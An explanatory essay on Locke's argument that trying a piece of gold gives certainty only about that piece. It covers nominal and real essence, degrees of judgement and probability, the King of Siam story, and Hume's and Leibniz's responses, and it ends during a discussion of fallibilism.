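# From Tested Instances to Untested Cases: Locke's Gold, the Problem of Induction, and Why Experience Gives Judgement Rather Than Certainty

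## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

The problem of induction concerns what people may believe about cases they have not examined, given the cases they have. Suppose someone hammers a piece of gold, a yellow, heavy, fusible body (one that melts in heat), and finds that it is malleable, meaning that it flattens without breaking. What may that person now say about the next yellow, heavy, fusible body? The English philosopher John Locke answered in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689) that the trial gives certainty only about the body tested. If the piece had cracked instead, the person would be certain that it was brittle, but no more certain than before about other such bodies.

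Locke (1632–1704) was an Oxford academic and physician who knew experimental work first-hand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Locke* (2001), he shared a laboratory in Oxford with another doctor, learned his theory of matter from Robert Boyle, and did medical research with Thomas Sydenham, who trusted careful observation of disease over talk of its underlying causes. The *Essay* began when a discussion among five or six friends got stuck and Locke proposed that they first find out what human understanding is fitted to deal with. The gold example illustrates one of the limits he found.

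The question applies to more than gold. A foundry worker breaks three castings from a batch to see whether the metal is sound. An engineer runs a program on a thousand inputs before releasing it. Each has some tested instances, which are things examined for a property, and many untested cases, which are things of the same apparent kind that nobody has examined. Two claims about people in this position are easily confused. The first is that their tests do not make them certain about the untested cases, and the second is that their tests give them no support for any belief about those cases. Locke made only the first claim, and establishing it does not show that testing is worthless.

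### Deduction, induction and three conclusions

An argument is deductively valid if its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are true. One valid argument has the premises that every yellow, heavy, fusible body is malleable and that the lump in this bag is such a body, and the conclusion that the lump is malleable. Either premise might be false, but nobody can accept both and deny the conclusion without self-contradiction.

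Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, or to a general rule, where true premises do not guarantee the conclusion. For example, someone might infer that the lump in this bag is malleable because every yellow, heavy, fusible body that anyone has hammered so far was malleable. The premise may be true and the lump may still crack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* uses the example of bread. Bread of a certain appearance has nourished people so far, so they expect the next similar piece to nourish them, and they infer that bread of this sort is nourishing in general.

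Another difference is that new information can weaken an inductive argument without making its premises false. If the premises of the deductive argument are true, its conclusion is true whatever the tester learns about where the lump came from. But suppose the tester discovers that a forger has mixed another metal into the lump. The tester now has less reason to expect it to flatten, although the inductive argument's premise about earlier hammerings is still true.

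After one successful trial, a tester might draw any of three conclusions:

1. This body is malleable.
2. The next yellow, heavy, fusible body is malleable.
3. All yellow, heavy, fusible bodies are malleable.

The conclusion about this body more or less reports what the tester saw. (It goes slightly further, since the tester saw the lump flatten once, and calling it malleable suggests that it would flatten again. Locke does not raise this worry in the gold passage.) The other two conclusions also go beyond what the tester saw, and the one about all such bodies goes much further than the one about the next body. If all such bodies are malleable then the next one is, but the next one may be malleable even if some others are not. A single brittle lump refutes the claim about all of them, but may leave a prediction about the lump in the bag nearly as good as it was.

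Suppose that each untested lump has a 99% chance of being malleable, independently of the others. The chance that the next hundred lumps are all malleable is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37%. For the next thousand, it is about 0.004%. So a tester needs much less evidence from hammering to rely on the next lump than to rely on a general law.

### Locke's vocabulary: ideas, knowledge and judgement

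Locke's answer sounds more extreme than it is, because he used the word "knowledge" far more narrowly than most people do. His definition starts from ideas. An idea, for him, is whatever the mind has immediately before it when it perceives or thinks, and he held that the mind has no other immediate object. White and round are ideas. Gold is a complex idea, which people put together from simpler ones such as a certain yellowness, a certain weight and fusibility.

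Knowledge is then the perception that two ideas agree or disagree. To perceive this is to see it with the mind. Anyone who considers white and black sees at once that white is not black. It takes longer to see that the three angles of a triangle equal two right angles, because this needs a proof. But a person who has followed the proof perceives that this equality is inseparable from the idea of a triangle. Without such perception, Locke says, we may "fancy, guess, or believe", but we do not know.

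Locke sorts the possible agreements between ideas into four kinds and gives an example of each. "Blue is not yellow" concerns identity. The claim that two triangles on equal bases between the same parallels are equal concerns relation. "Iron is susceptible of magnetical impressions" concerns co-existence, meaning that certain qualities go together in one thing. "God is" concerns real existence. The question about gold falls under co-existence. When people call gold "fixed", they mean that it can stay in the fire without burning away, and Locke takes them to be claiming that this power always accompanies the yellowness, weight and other qualities that make up their idea of gold. Asking whether yellow, heavy, fusible bodies are malleable likewise means asking whether malleability always accompanies those qualities.

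The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Philosophy of Science* lists the three kinds of knowledge that Locke recognised: intuitive knowledge, which is immediate, as with white and black; demonstrative knowledge, which needs intermediate steps, as with the triangle; and sensitive knowledge, which comes through the senses and concerns particular things present to them. The tester's knowledge of the lump on the anvil is sensitive knowledge. The encyclopedia counts only intuitive and demonstrative knowledge as certain, but in the gold passage Locke himself speaks of "certain knowledge" as far as experience reaches. This discrepancy matters little for the example, because Locke is contrasting the lump under the hammer with every other lump.

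Locke uses "judgement" (he spelled it "judgment") for belief that falls short of knowledge. To judge is to take two ideas to agree or disagree without perceiving that they must. A judgement is right if things really are as the person presumes, but that does not make it knowledge. Someone who expects the next lump to flatten, and then watches it flatten, judged rightly beforehand but did not know. Everyday English uses "know" more loosely, and most people would say they know that the next slice from a good loaf will not poison them. Locke would say that they judge it, though he would still act on that judgement.

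### Nominal and real essence

Locke's other two technical terms concern what makes a lump gold. The nominal essence of a kind is the set of observable qualities by which we decide that a thing belongs to it. The real essence of a thing is the inner constitution on which its observable qualities depend. Locke's example was the ring on his finger. Its colour, weight, fusibility and fixedness give it the right to the name "gold", so they make up the nominal essence. The real essence is the arrangement of the ring's imperceptibly small parts, on which those qualities depend. Locke did not know what that arrangement was.

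In his chapter *Of the Names of Substances*, Locke compares two people's ideas of the famous clock at Strasburg. A countryman sees the hand move and hears the clock strike. Another man knows all the springs and wheels inside, so his idea of the clock is quite different. Locke thought that everyone, including chemists, is in the countryman's position with gold.

This departed from the Scholastic view taught in the universities, which medieval philosophers had developed from Aristotle. On that view, each natural thing has a "substantial form" that both makes it a member of its kind and causes its characteristic qualities. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Real Essence* explains, Locke assigned these roles to different essences. Real essences cause a thing's qualities, while nominal essences determine which kind it belongs to. People make nominal essences by picking out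 some of the many resemblances in nature and attaching a name to them.

It follows that two lumps can share a name but differ in their internal makeup. Locke thought this happened often. He reports that chemists sometimes fail to find in one parcel of sulphur, antimony or vitriol the qualities they found in another. So an untested case "of the same apparent kind" as a tested instance shares its nominal essence, but may or may not share its real essence.

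People make nominal essences, so they can make them differently. Locke himself sometimes includes malleability among the qualities that define gold and sometimes leaves it out. This changes what "all gold is malleable" means. If malleability is part of the definition, the sentence is true only because nobody will call a lump that cracks "gold", and it doesn't help predict whether a lump nobody has hammered will crack. It is safer to ask whether all yellow, heavy, fusible bodies are malleable, because that keeps the question about the lumps rather than the word.

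The triangle is Locke's standard contrast to gold, because in a triangle the two essences are the same. The word "triangle" means a figure that encloses a space between three lines, and all the properties of triangles follow from that. So a geometer can prove something with one diagram and know that it holds for every possible triangle. If the relations between ideas could change from case to case, Locke remarks, the geometer's knowledge "would not reach beyond that particular diagram", and each new triangle would need a new proof. The person with the hammer is in that situation and has to try each new lump, and Locke's argument from gold is meant to explain why.

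### Four grades of doubt about induction

People who say that they doubt induction may mean quite different things. The historian of philosophy J. R. Milton distinguishes four grades of doubt:

1. Induction is not deductively valid.
2. Induction yields probability but never certainty.
3. Induction gives universal claims no probability above zero.
4. Induction has no rational foundation.

Induction is by definition not deductively valid, and a person can accept this without feeling any doubt about gold. Aristotle and his medieval followers drew universal truths from limited experience and regarded the results as certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Locke's philosophy of science attributes this certainty to their belief that human faculties are made to grasp the natures of things through experience. They therefore saw no need for a further argument to get from the sample to the universal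 truth.

Locke holds that induction yields probability but never certainty. The claim that it yields probability is easy to overlook. He allows that a man accustomed to regular experiments will "guess righter" about the unknown properties of bodies than a stranger to them will, but he classes the result as "judgment and opinion, not knowledge and certainty". The experimenter's trials improve his guesses about a lump he has not tried, but they do not give him knowledge of it.

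The claim about zero probability concerns only universal conclusions. A person can hold it and still think it very probable that the next lump will flatten, or even the next fifty. The arithmetic above gives some feel for how this could be. If every lump has the same independent 99% chance, the probability of an unbroken run falls towards zero as the number of lumps grows without limit. (The arithmetic does not establish that universal claims always deserve a probability of zero. It assumes that each lump is a separate gamble, and a tester might instead give some weight to there being a law that makes every lump malleable.)

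The claim that induction has no rational foundation goes much further than Locke's view and conflicts with it. If a thousand successful trials give no reason at all to expect the next lump to flatten, then they do not make its flattening probable either, and the experienced chemist has no better reason for his guess than the stranger has for his. Most readers attribute this claim to the Scottish philosopher David Hume because of an argument he published in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and again, in a shorter form, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748).

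Scholars do not all accept this attribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on induction describes the sceptical reading as the predominant one throughout history, but it also gives two others. Don Garrett and David Owen think Hume is doing psychology, describing how the mind passes from past cases to new ones without judging whether it is entitled to. Other interpreters think he meant to exclude only the kind of justification that rationalist philosophers of his time had in mind. Hume himself stressed that he accepted that people draw such inferences and was asking what the inferences are founded on.

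## Locke's argument from gold

Locke's claim about certainty is weaker than the one most readers attribute to Hume. He argues for it in two places in Book IV of the *Essay*. The chapter *Of Universal Propositions* deals with statements about a whole kind, such as "all gold is fixed". A later chapter, on how people can improve their knowledge, discusses what someone learns by testing a single piece of gold.

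Locke did not number his steps. Put together, the two chapters come to roughly this:

1. To be certain that every member of a kind has some further property, a person must know what makes a thing a member, and must perceive a necessary connection between that and the property.
2. People use "gold" either for whatever has a certain unknown real essence, or for whatever has the qualities in a nominal essence.
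3. If "gold" stands for an unknown real essence, nobody can be certain which bodies are gold, or perceive what follows from being gold.
4. If "gold" stands for a nominal essence, malleability is either one of the defining qualities or it is not.
5. If it is, "all gold is malleable" is certain, but someone who asserts it reports only what the word means.
6. If it is not, nobody can perceive a necessary connection between malleability and the defining qualities.
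7. So nobody can be certain that all gold is malleable, except as a remark about the word.
8. A tester knows an untried lump only as a yellow, heavy, fusible body, and perceives no necessary connection between those qualities and malleability. So the tester cannot be certain about that lump either.
9. The senses do make the tester certain whether the lump under the hammer flattens.
10. So trial makes the tester certain of the piece tried, and of no other.

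The conclusion leaves open whether all gold is in fact malleable. *Of Universal Propositions* distinguishes two kinds of certainty. "Certainty of truth" requires only that the words express how the ideas really relate to each other, while "certainty of knowledge" requires that someone perceive that relation. Locke denies only that people have certainty of knowledge that all gold is malleable. He allows that malleability may have a hidden connection with gold's other qualities, through the arrangement of its imperceptibly small parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to him the stronger view that such causal connections are necessary, although people can hardly ever discern them.

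A tester needs much less evidence to rely on the next lump of gold than to rely on a general law, but the same is not true of certainty. To be certain that the next lump is malleable before hammering it, the tester would have to see that yellowness, weight and fusibility bring malleability with them, and anyone who saw that would have seen it for every lump. So on Locke's view, people can be certain about all the untried lumps or about none.

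The argument applies to more than metals. Locke also denies that anyone can be certain that hemlock will poison all men, because nothing in the ordinary idea of a man (a body of a certain shape, with sense, voluntary motion and reason) has a visible connection with what hemlock does. He notes that some animals eat it safely.

### When malleability is part of the definition

Locke grants that "all gold is malleable" is certain when malleability is part of the definition of gold, but only in the way that "a centaur is four-footed" is certain, even though there are no centaurs. Likewise, if malleability were part of the definition and every yellow, heavy, fusible lump in the world turned out to be brittle, "all gold is malleable" would still be certain, but there would be no gold.

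Locke calls such statements trifling and discusses them in the chapter *Of Trifling Propositions*. He compares a person who reasons only from his own definitions to a man who calls one counter a pound, another a shilling and a third a penny. The man can add up a large sum correctly and be no richer. The one legitimate use of trifling statements is to teach vocabulary. For example, "Lead is a metal" is informative to someone who knows the word "metal" but not the word "lead".

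Some statements are both certain and informative, as geometry shows. If someone extends one side of a triangle, the angle outside the figure is bigger than either of the two opposite angles inside it. The definition of a triangle doesn't mention outside angles, so a person who proves this learns something new, but it is still certain because it follows necessarily from what a triangle is. Locke's complaint about gold is that we can see almost nothing that follows from its definition in this way. He concludes that general statements about substances are mostly trifling if they are certain, and uncertain if they are instructive.

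He says "mostly" because he allows a few exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two: anything with a shape must be extended in space, and anything that gives or receives motion by impact must be solid. *Of Universal Propositions* adds that qualities perceived by the same sense can exclude each other. For example, a surface that is yellow all over cannot also be blue all over. So a tester can be certain, without testing, that every lump of gold takes up space, but this doesn't help a goldsmith.

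### Why a longer definition does not close the gap

The obvious remedy is to add what we learn to the definition. If trials show that gold is malleable, we can define "gold" as a yellow, heavy, fusible, malleable body. Locke thinks people do this, and he describes doing it himself after finding that every piece he had tried was malleable. But he denies that it gives him any certainty about the remaining properties of such bodies.

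A tester starts with the short definition of gold as yellow, heavy and fusible. Those three qualities don't settle whether gold is malleable, so she hammers a lump, and it flattens. She adds malleability to the definition. The four qualities don't settle whether gold is fixed, so she leaves the lump in a furnace and finds that none of it burns away. She adds fixedness, but the definition still doesn't settle whether gold dissolves in aqua regia, a mixture of nitric and hydrochloric acids, so she has to test it with the acid.

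| Qualities in the definition | Open question | How she has to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow, heavy, fusible | Is it malleable? | Hammer it |
| The same, plus malleable | Is it fixed? | Leave it in the fire |
| The same, plus fixed | Does it dissolve in aqua regia? | Put it in the acid |
| The same, plus soluble in aqua regia | Does it have some further property? | Try it again |

The definition grows, but she never perceives a necessary connection between the qualities already in it and the next one. Locke makes the general point in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, saying that where any four of gold's qualities are present, we cannot know for certain that "the fifth will be there also", however probable it may be.

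Writing malleability into the definition of gold doesn't help the tester predict whether an untested lump will flatten or crack. Suppose a store holds a hundred yellow, heavy, fusible lumps, of which 97 would flatten under a hammer and three would crack. If "gold" means only what is yellow, heavy and fusible, all hundred lumps are gold and "all gold is malleable" is false. If the definition also includes malleability, only 97 are gold and the statement is true. Under either definition, a lump that nobody has hammered has a three in a hundred chance of cracking, and the only way to be certain is to hit it. The longer definition changes only how the tester describes her doubt, since she is now unsure whether the lump is gold rather than whether this piece of gold is malleable.

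Locke thought nobody was close to a complete list of gold's properties. In a passage quoted in Milton's thesis *The Influence of the Nominalist Movement on the Scientific Thought of Bacon* (1982), he guesses that a careful examiner could list ten times as many properties of gold as most people know. Pooling what everyone knows might give a hundred times as many as any one person has in mind, and even that might not be a thousandth part of what remains to be discovered. One reason to believe him is that so many of these properties are powers to affect other bodies or be affected by them, so for every new solvent we can ask whether gold dissolves in it.

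But suppose somebody did complete the definition of gold. It would include every property of gold, so every general statement about gold would be trifling. Nobody could be certain that a lump was gold without carrying out every trial on it, including the one that dissolves it. The definition would therefore be useless for predicting anything with certainty, because once the tester was entitled to call a lump gold, there would be nothing left to predict about it.

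Locke nevertheless recommends making our ideas of substances as complete as we can. A longer list of properties makes the word "more precise and determinate" (*Of Universal Propositions*), so people who use it are more likely to be talking about the same things. He also allows that a longer list may help someone to conjecture, and his account of judgement covers how far conjecture can go.

### When "gold" names an unknown real essence

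A defender of the Scholastic philosophy taught in the universities would reject the choice between definitions. On this view, a lump is gold because of its inner nature, regardless of which qualities anyone includes in a definition of gold.

Locke replies in *Of Universal Propositions* that this makes things worse. If being gold consists in having a real essence that we know nothing about, we cannot be certain that any particular lump has it. He says we are "incurably ignorant" on the point, and compares us to a blind man trying to tell which flowers have the colour of a pansy when he has no idea of that colour. On this reading, we cannot even be certain that all gold is yellow.

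The difficulty also applies to the tested piece. When the tester hammers a lump and it flattens, she is certain that this body is malleable, but not that she has learned anything about gold, since the lump may lack the hidden essence. When "gold" was defined by the nominal essence, she at least knew which bodies she was talking about.

Locke then adds a second point, which would stand even if somebody solved the first. Imagine that we could somehow pick out exactly the parcels of matter that have the real essence of gold, while still having no idea what that essence was. We still could not be certain that all of them were malleable, because nobody can perceive a necessary connection between malleability and something of which they have no idea. A reliable way of sorting lumps would not by itself tell us what follows from being in the pile. (Whether actually knowing the essence would help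 is a different question, and a harder one.)

### What surrounds the gold

Locke thought that a lump's malleability, unlike its shape, might depend on the bodies around it. In *Of Universal Propositions* he complains that people treat each substance as "an entire thing by itself, having all its qualities in itself", and overlook what other bodies contribute. He says that if a piece of gold were out of reach of every other body, it would at once lose its colour and weight. It might also lose its malleability and become perfectly friable, or crumbly. Water left to itself would stop being fluid. Most animals die without air for more than a short time, and most would probably die if the earth were a little nearer to the sun or a little further away.

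Some of these guesses were more accurate than others. Weight is a pull between bodies, so a lump of gold alone in the universe would weigh nothing, though it would keep its mass. Liquid water in a vacuum boils and freezes. But there is no good reason to think that gold would crumble if everything else disappeared. Tin is a better example of a metal that behaves roughly as Locke imagined. Ordinary white tin is malleable, but below about 13°C it can slowly change into a brittle grey form and fall to powder.

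A trial samples circumstances as well as pieces of metal. Suppose a workshop hammers a thousand pieces of white tin in July and every one flattens. Because the workshop tested them all in the same season, its records only show how tin behaves in July. Some of the pieces that passed might crumble during a long, cold winter.

This is hard to guard against because trials cannot reveal the effect of a condition that never changes during them. Locke's example is air. People know that animals depend on it only because animals sometimes have to go without it, so "the necessity of breathing has forced into our knowledge" a dependence we might otherwise have missed. He asks how many other dependences there may be that nobody has had occasion to notice. Workers in a workshop that had never been cold would have no reason to write "in warm weather" next to their results, even after a thousand more trials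 there.

The tester could put the circumstances into the definition and make her claim only about yellow, heavy, fusible bodies in air, at the temperature of her workshop, near the surface of the earth. This makes the claim safer, but it has the same problem as adding fixedness and solubility. She would need to know that she had listed every circumstance that matters, and she cannot perceive that. Locke supposed that the list might extend, for all we know, as far as the remotest stars. A goldsmith surely doesn't need to worry about anything that distant, but the argument requires only that there be some relevant circumstance the tester has not thought of or cannot rule out.

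### How long does the certainty last?

If gold's qualities depend on what surrounds it, can the tester be certain even that the lump she hammered is malleable, or only that it flattened when she hammered it at noon?

Someone who sees a lump of gold flatten under a hammer and calls it malleable is already predicting how it will respond to later blows. She will not find a visible necessary connection between its flattening today and its flattening tomorrow, just as she found none between yellowness and malleability. By Locke's own standard, then, her certainty ought to cover only the flattening she witnessed. Locke claims slightly too much when he writes that by trying we can certainly know whether a body is malleable.

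Locke does apply the stricter standard elsewhere in the *Essay*, in the chapter on our knowledge of the existence of other things. He says that if he saw a man a minute ago and is now alone, he cannot be certain that the man still exists, because the man's existence then has no necessary connection with his existence now. The same reasoning should apply to the lump's malleability.

A further reason for caution is that some trials change the thing they test. Hammering hardens gold and many other metals, which is why smiths reheat a piece between rounds of hammering to soften it. A piece that has flattened once may therefore be somewhat more likely to crack the next time. Testing with aqua regia is more drastic because it destroys the sample. The tester who dissolves a lump is certain that it was soluble, but no longer has the lump to use that knowledge on.

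The argument concludes that trial makes the tester certain of the piece tried, but it should say only that trial makes her certain of how that piece behaved on that occasion. This correction strengthens Locke's conclusion, because it means that even expectations about a tested piece go beyond what the tester has observed. She still has better grounds for predicting how the same lump will behave tomorrow than how a new lump will, since the same lump has presumably kept most of its inner makeup overnight. But those grounds support a judgement that it will flatten, which Locke would not count as knowledge.

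### Does certainty need a perceived connection?

The most important premise is the first, that a person can be certain about a whole kind only if she perceives a necessary connection. As stated, it is false, or at least too broad. Someone who hammers every lump in a bag of ten can be certain that they all flattened, even if she doesn't know why. Locke can accept this, because her certainty is about ten particular lumps that she has tried. The premise should cover only kinds with untried members, such as gold.

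With that restriction, the premise follows from Locke's definition of knowledge as the perception that ideas agree or disagree. But the definition is open to question. Milton points out that Locke assumes without argument, from his earliest drafts onwards, that all knowledge is certain. In the twentieth century, Karl Popper and his followers spoke of conjectural knowledge, which may turn out to be false. Milton suspects that Locke would have thought them mad.

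Locke's critics did press him on related points. When Edward Stillingfleet, the Bishop of Worcester, wanted to speak of the certainty of faith, Locke replied that Stillingfleet might as well speak of "the Knowledge of Believing". He told Jonas Proast, his opponent in a dispute about religious toleration, that "Believing in the highest degree of Assurance, is not Knowledge". Locke accepted that some probabilities are so clear that we cannot help assenting to them. But he held that a merely probable proof always leaves a visible possibility that things are otherwise, and that this is enough to distinguish belief from knowledge.

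Much of this is a dispute about the word "know". However we use the word, the tester's trials are consistent with the next lump cracking. Philosophers who disagreed with Locke about a great deal accepted this. In *New Essays*, his reply to Locke, the German philosopher Leibniz held that however many particular experiences we have of a universal truth, induction cannot assure us of it for ever unless reason shows us that it is necessary.

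Someone might instead attack the other premise, that nobody can perceive a connection between malleability and gold's defining qualities. Locke does not prove that this is impossible, but issues a challenge, saying he "would gladly meet with one general affirmation concerning any quality of gold" that anyone can certainly know to be true. If somebody did discover a necessary connection between malleability and gold's colour or weight, he says, "all gold is malleable" would be as certain as the theorem about the angles of a triangle. So the premise describes the limits of what people can perceive, and a discovery could in principle overturn it.

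### The rejection of real universals

Locke could not draw certain universal truths from a few cases, as the Aristotelians had done. Milton connects this with an old dispute about universals. A universal here is a single nature that many things share, such as a nature of gold present in every lump. Realists hold that such natures exist. Nominalists, as Milton uses the word, hold that everything that exists is an individual, and Locke was a nominalist.

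For Aristotle, experience of particular cases ends with the universal coming to rest in the soul. A person who has grasped the universal can use the general word and state the essence of the thing. If someone can grasp the nature of gold from a few lumps, and every other lump has that same nature, then the untested lumps pose no special problem. Milton argues that the modern problem of induction presupposes that no such natures exist.

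Locke held that the world contains only individual things, such as particular lumps of gold, and that general ideas exist only in the mind. As Milton reconstructs it, a general truth must then rest either on relations between ideas or on a large, perhaps infinite, number of separate facts about individual things in the world. People can be certain of the relations between their ideas but may learn nothing about the world from them, and nobody can check all the separate facts.

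In a draft of 1671, Locke applied this dilemma to every universal statement, so that each was either certain but merely verbal or instructive but uncertain. By the time of the *Essay* he had narrowed it to statements about substances such as gold. To exempt mathematics and morality, he argued that the real and nominal essences of a triangle, or of theft, are the same because the mind makes both.

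Milton finds this defence unconvincing. A thunderstorm is not a substance, so by Locke's scheme people should make its essence, but they had to discover what a thunderstorm is. A clock is a substance for Locke, yet people do make its inner workings. Milton concludes that the important distinction is between things we make and things we do not. Even in geometry, people choose to define a rhombus as a parallelogram with equal sides, but they do not choose that its diagonals cross at right angles. These objections damage Locke's account of mathematics more than his account of gold, because gold counts as something people do not make under both Locke's distinction and Milton's.

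Locke's argument from gold probably depends less on nominalism than Milton's history might suggest. Milton describes the Aristotelian position as the view that real universals exist and that the intellect can grasp them. Locke's argument requires denying only the second claim. A philosopher could believe that every lump of gold shares a single nature, but doubt that anyone grasps this nature by examining a few lumps. That philosopher would still be uncertain whether the next yellow, heavy, fusible body had the nature of gold, and would have to hammer it to find out whether it was malleable.

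## Judgement: what experience gives in place of certainty

A tester who cannot be certain that the next lump of gold is malleable may still have to decide whether to buy it. Locke writes in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2* that a man who refused to eat until he had a demonstration that his food would nourish him could do little but "sit still and perish". He thinks people have only "the twilight" of probability in most of what concerns them, and that judgement is the faculty they use in such cases.

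Because experiments on bodies yield only judgement, Locke suspected that natural philosophy, the study of bodies and their causes, could never become a science, by which he meant a system of certain truths like geometry. But Lu-Adler points out in *Locke on Scientific Methodology* that Locke did not want to discourage people from studying nature. On this reading, he rejected Descartes's plan to derive physics from metaphysics with certainty, and sided with Boyle, who proposed hypotheses about causes and used experiments to find out how probable they were.

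Locke also valued what experimenters had achieved. He thought that whoever made known the right use of "kin kina", the bark from which chemists later extracted quinine, had saved more lives than the builders of hospitals. Nobody had demonstrated that the bark would help the next patient with a fever, but physicians judged that it would because it had helped others.

### Better and worse judgements

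Locke defines probability by contrast with demonstration. In a demonstration, each step has a visible and unchanging connection with the next. In a probable argument, the connection holds only for the most part, or seems to, but this is enough to make someone judge the conclusion true rather than false. His example is the theorem about the angles of a triangle. A geometer who has followed the proof knows the theorem. Another man, who has never studied the proof but hears the theorem from a reliable mathematician, judges it true without knowing it, because such people usually tell the truth about such things.

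Two judgements can both fall short of knowledge even though one is much better supported than the other. Locke describes remembering some water he saw yesterday, with coloured bubbles on it. He can see neither today, so he is not certain that either still exists. But he thinks it "exceedingly much more probable" that the water does, because people have observed that water lasts much longer than bubbles. If past observations gave no support to beliefs about unobserved things, he would have no reason to think the water more likely to still exist.

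Locke recognises two grounds of probability, a person's own experience and the testimony of others. To weigh testimony, we should consider how many witnesses there are, how honest and skilled they are, what they want, whether their account is consistent and whether anyone contradicts it. We should then assent as firmly as the balance of evidence warrants. Locke does not count an opinion's popularity as evidence because, he says, men would then have reason to be Papists in Spain and Lutherans in Sweden. He also thinks that testimony weakens each time someone passes it on, and he approves of the English legal rule that admits an attested copy of a record but not a copy of the copy. By the same reasoning, if an assayer hammers ten lumps and a hundred books repeat his report, the buyer still has evidence from only ten lumps.

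Locke calls the highest degree of assent "assurance". We reach it when our own unvarying experience agrees with what everyone else reports, for example that fire melts lead, or that iron sinks in water but floats on mercury. Assurance extends to predictions that such things will happen again, and Locke says we reasonably take these events to be the effects of "steady and regular causes". The next degree is "confidence", which we have when good witnesses report a particular case of something that is usually true. Most men prefer their private advantage to the public good, so when every historian says that the emperor Tiberius did, it is extremely probable. Even where experience favours neither side, as with whether a bird flew left or right, we cannot help believing honest witnesses whom nobody contradicts. When witnesses contradict experience or each other, Locke thinks that no precise rule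 is possible, and our assent may sink through conjecture and doubt to disbelief.

If goldsmiths everywhere have always found gold malleable, the expectation that the next lump will flatten has the highest degree of probability, like the expectation that lead will melt when heated. Someone who has hammered only one lump and heard nothing from anyone else has much weaker grounds for it. Locke calls both beliefs judgements, so his verdict that the practised experimenter has only "judgment and opinion" sounds more dismissive than it is. Those words cover everything from hunches to beliefs we treat in practice as certain.

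Locke thought that people rank judgements by reason, not merely by habit. Reason perceives probable connections as well as necessary ones, he held, and the opinions of someone who doesn't perceive them are "the effects of chance and hazard". Hume would later deny that reason finds even a probable connection between past cases and new ones. But however carefully a person judges, she may have missed evidence that would make the opposite conclusion more probable.

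### Reasoning by analogy

Nobody can observe the tiny parts of burning wood or testify about them, so Locke relies on analogy. Rubbing two bodies together hard produces heat and sometimes fire, so he infers that heat probably consists in a violent agitation of the tiny parts of the burning matter. Later physics roughly confirmed this.

Locke also used analogy to argue for angels. He reasoned that the creatures below us seem to descend by small steps, without large gaps, so there are probably many ranks of intelligent beings above us, rising by similar steps towards God. As an analogy, this looks much like his argument about heat, but the two differ when judged by his advice elsewhere to examine many particulars and make several experiments before adopting a hypothesis. An experimenter can follow that advice when studying heat, but it is hard to see how anyone could follow it when studying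 angels.

### The King of Siam

Locke illustrates the clash between experience and testimony with a story about a Dutch ambassador to Siam, now Thailand. The ambassador told the king that water in Holland sometimes became so hard in cold weather that men walked on it, and that it would bear an elephant. The king replied that he had believed the ambassador's other strange stories because he seemed a sober, fair man, "but now I am sure you lie".

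An Englishman who hears that someone walked on a frozen river in a hard winter believes it easily, because it fits what he has seen himself. The king had only the ambassador's word for it, and all his own experience of water seemed to count against it. By Locke's rules, he was right to be harder to convince than the Englishman, but wrong to be certain, because Locke's standard allows nobody to be certain merely from never having seen hard water.

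The king's experience was excellent evidence that the river outside his palace would be liquid the next day, but poor evidence about a Dutch canal in January, because all the water he had seen was warm. Seeing ten times as much warm water would not have helped, just as hammering more tin in July cannot show what a long winter does to the metal. Uniform experience supports a prediction about a new case only if the new case resembles the old ones in whatever respects matter.

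Hume tells a similar story in the *Enquiry*, in his chapter on miracles, about an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume says that the prince "reasoned justly" and naturally needed very strong testimony before believing them. But he adds that frost was not contrary to the prince's experience, even though it did not conform to it. He explains this distinction in a footnote, using the people of Sumatra as his example. They have always seen liquid water in their own climate, so they should regard the freezing of their own rivers as a prodigy. But they have never seen water in Muscovy in winter, so they cannot reasonably be positive about what happens to it there. On this account, the King of Siam was entitled to ask for more witnesses, but not to call the ambassador a liar.

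Hume also remarks that water does not harden gradually as it gets colder. It stays completely liquid down to the freezing point and then turns solid, so even careful extrapolation can fail. Suppose the king had sent jars of water up a mountain and had his servants test them at 30°C, 20°C and 10°C. He would have varied the condition that matters, and the water would still have poured from every jar. The results would have made him more confident in his mistaken belief that water stays liquid in Holland's cold. He would have done better to listen to the ambassador, who had been there.

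### Leibniz's moral certainty

Leibniz thought that long trial gives a kind of certainty, not just judgement. He wrote the *New Essays* as a dialogue in which Philalethes speaks for Locke and Theophilus for Leibniz. In the modernised version on the website Early Modern Texts, Philalethes repeats the argument that nobody can be certain that all gold is fixed. Theophilus replies that we know the heaviest body known on earth is fixed "almost as certainly" as we know the sun will rise tomorrow, because people have experienced it a hundred thousand times. He calls this "a certainty of experience and of fact", and says that we have it even though we don't know how fixedness is linked with gold's other qualities.

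A little later he calls it moral or physical certainty, to distinguish it from metaphysical certainty, which requires necessity. *Principles of Metaphysical Certainty* (2025) quotes Leibniz's definition of the morally certain as whatever has so many indications in its favour that it is "incomparably more probable than its opposite".

Locke would probably deny little of this. He says that assurance governs our thoughts "as absolutely" as a demonstration does, and Leibniz agrees that moral certainty is not necessity. They would presumably be equally confident about the next lump of gold. Leibniz partly concedes that the dispute is about a word. He suggests that opinion based on likelihood may deserve to be called knowledge, since otherwise nearly all historical knowledge would collapse, but he adds "call it what you will." He mainly wanted a proper study of degrees of probability, which the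 logic textbooks of his day lacked.

There may be one real difference between Locke and Leibniz. Locke introduces assurance as a degree of belief about particular matters of fact, such as this fire melting that lead, although he extends it to the settled properties of bodies. Leibniz plainly claims moral certainty for a general proposition, that gold is "fixed", which the modernised version explains as meaning that no gold can be boiled into a vapour. That proposition is false. Gold boils at a little under 3,000°C, far hotter than any furnace of Leibniz's time. His hundred thousand trials were good evidence about goldsmiths' fires but poor evidence about fires twice as hot, just as the king's experience was poor evidence about Dutch canals.

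The possibility of error might not have troubled Leibniz much. He allowed that gold could turn out to be two substances that nobody had yet learned to tell apart, so he expected to revise some of what he said about it. But this means we can be morally certain and still be wrong, so Locke would have seen no reason to call moral certainty knowledge.

### Can people know what they might be wrong about?

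Many philosophers today would side with Leibniz about the word "knowledge". Fallibilists hold that a person can know something on evidence that does not rule out every possibility of error, though what she knows must be true. So if a tester has hammered a thousand lumps of gold and found them all malleable, and the next one is malleable too, she may well know this before she hits it.

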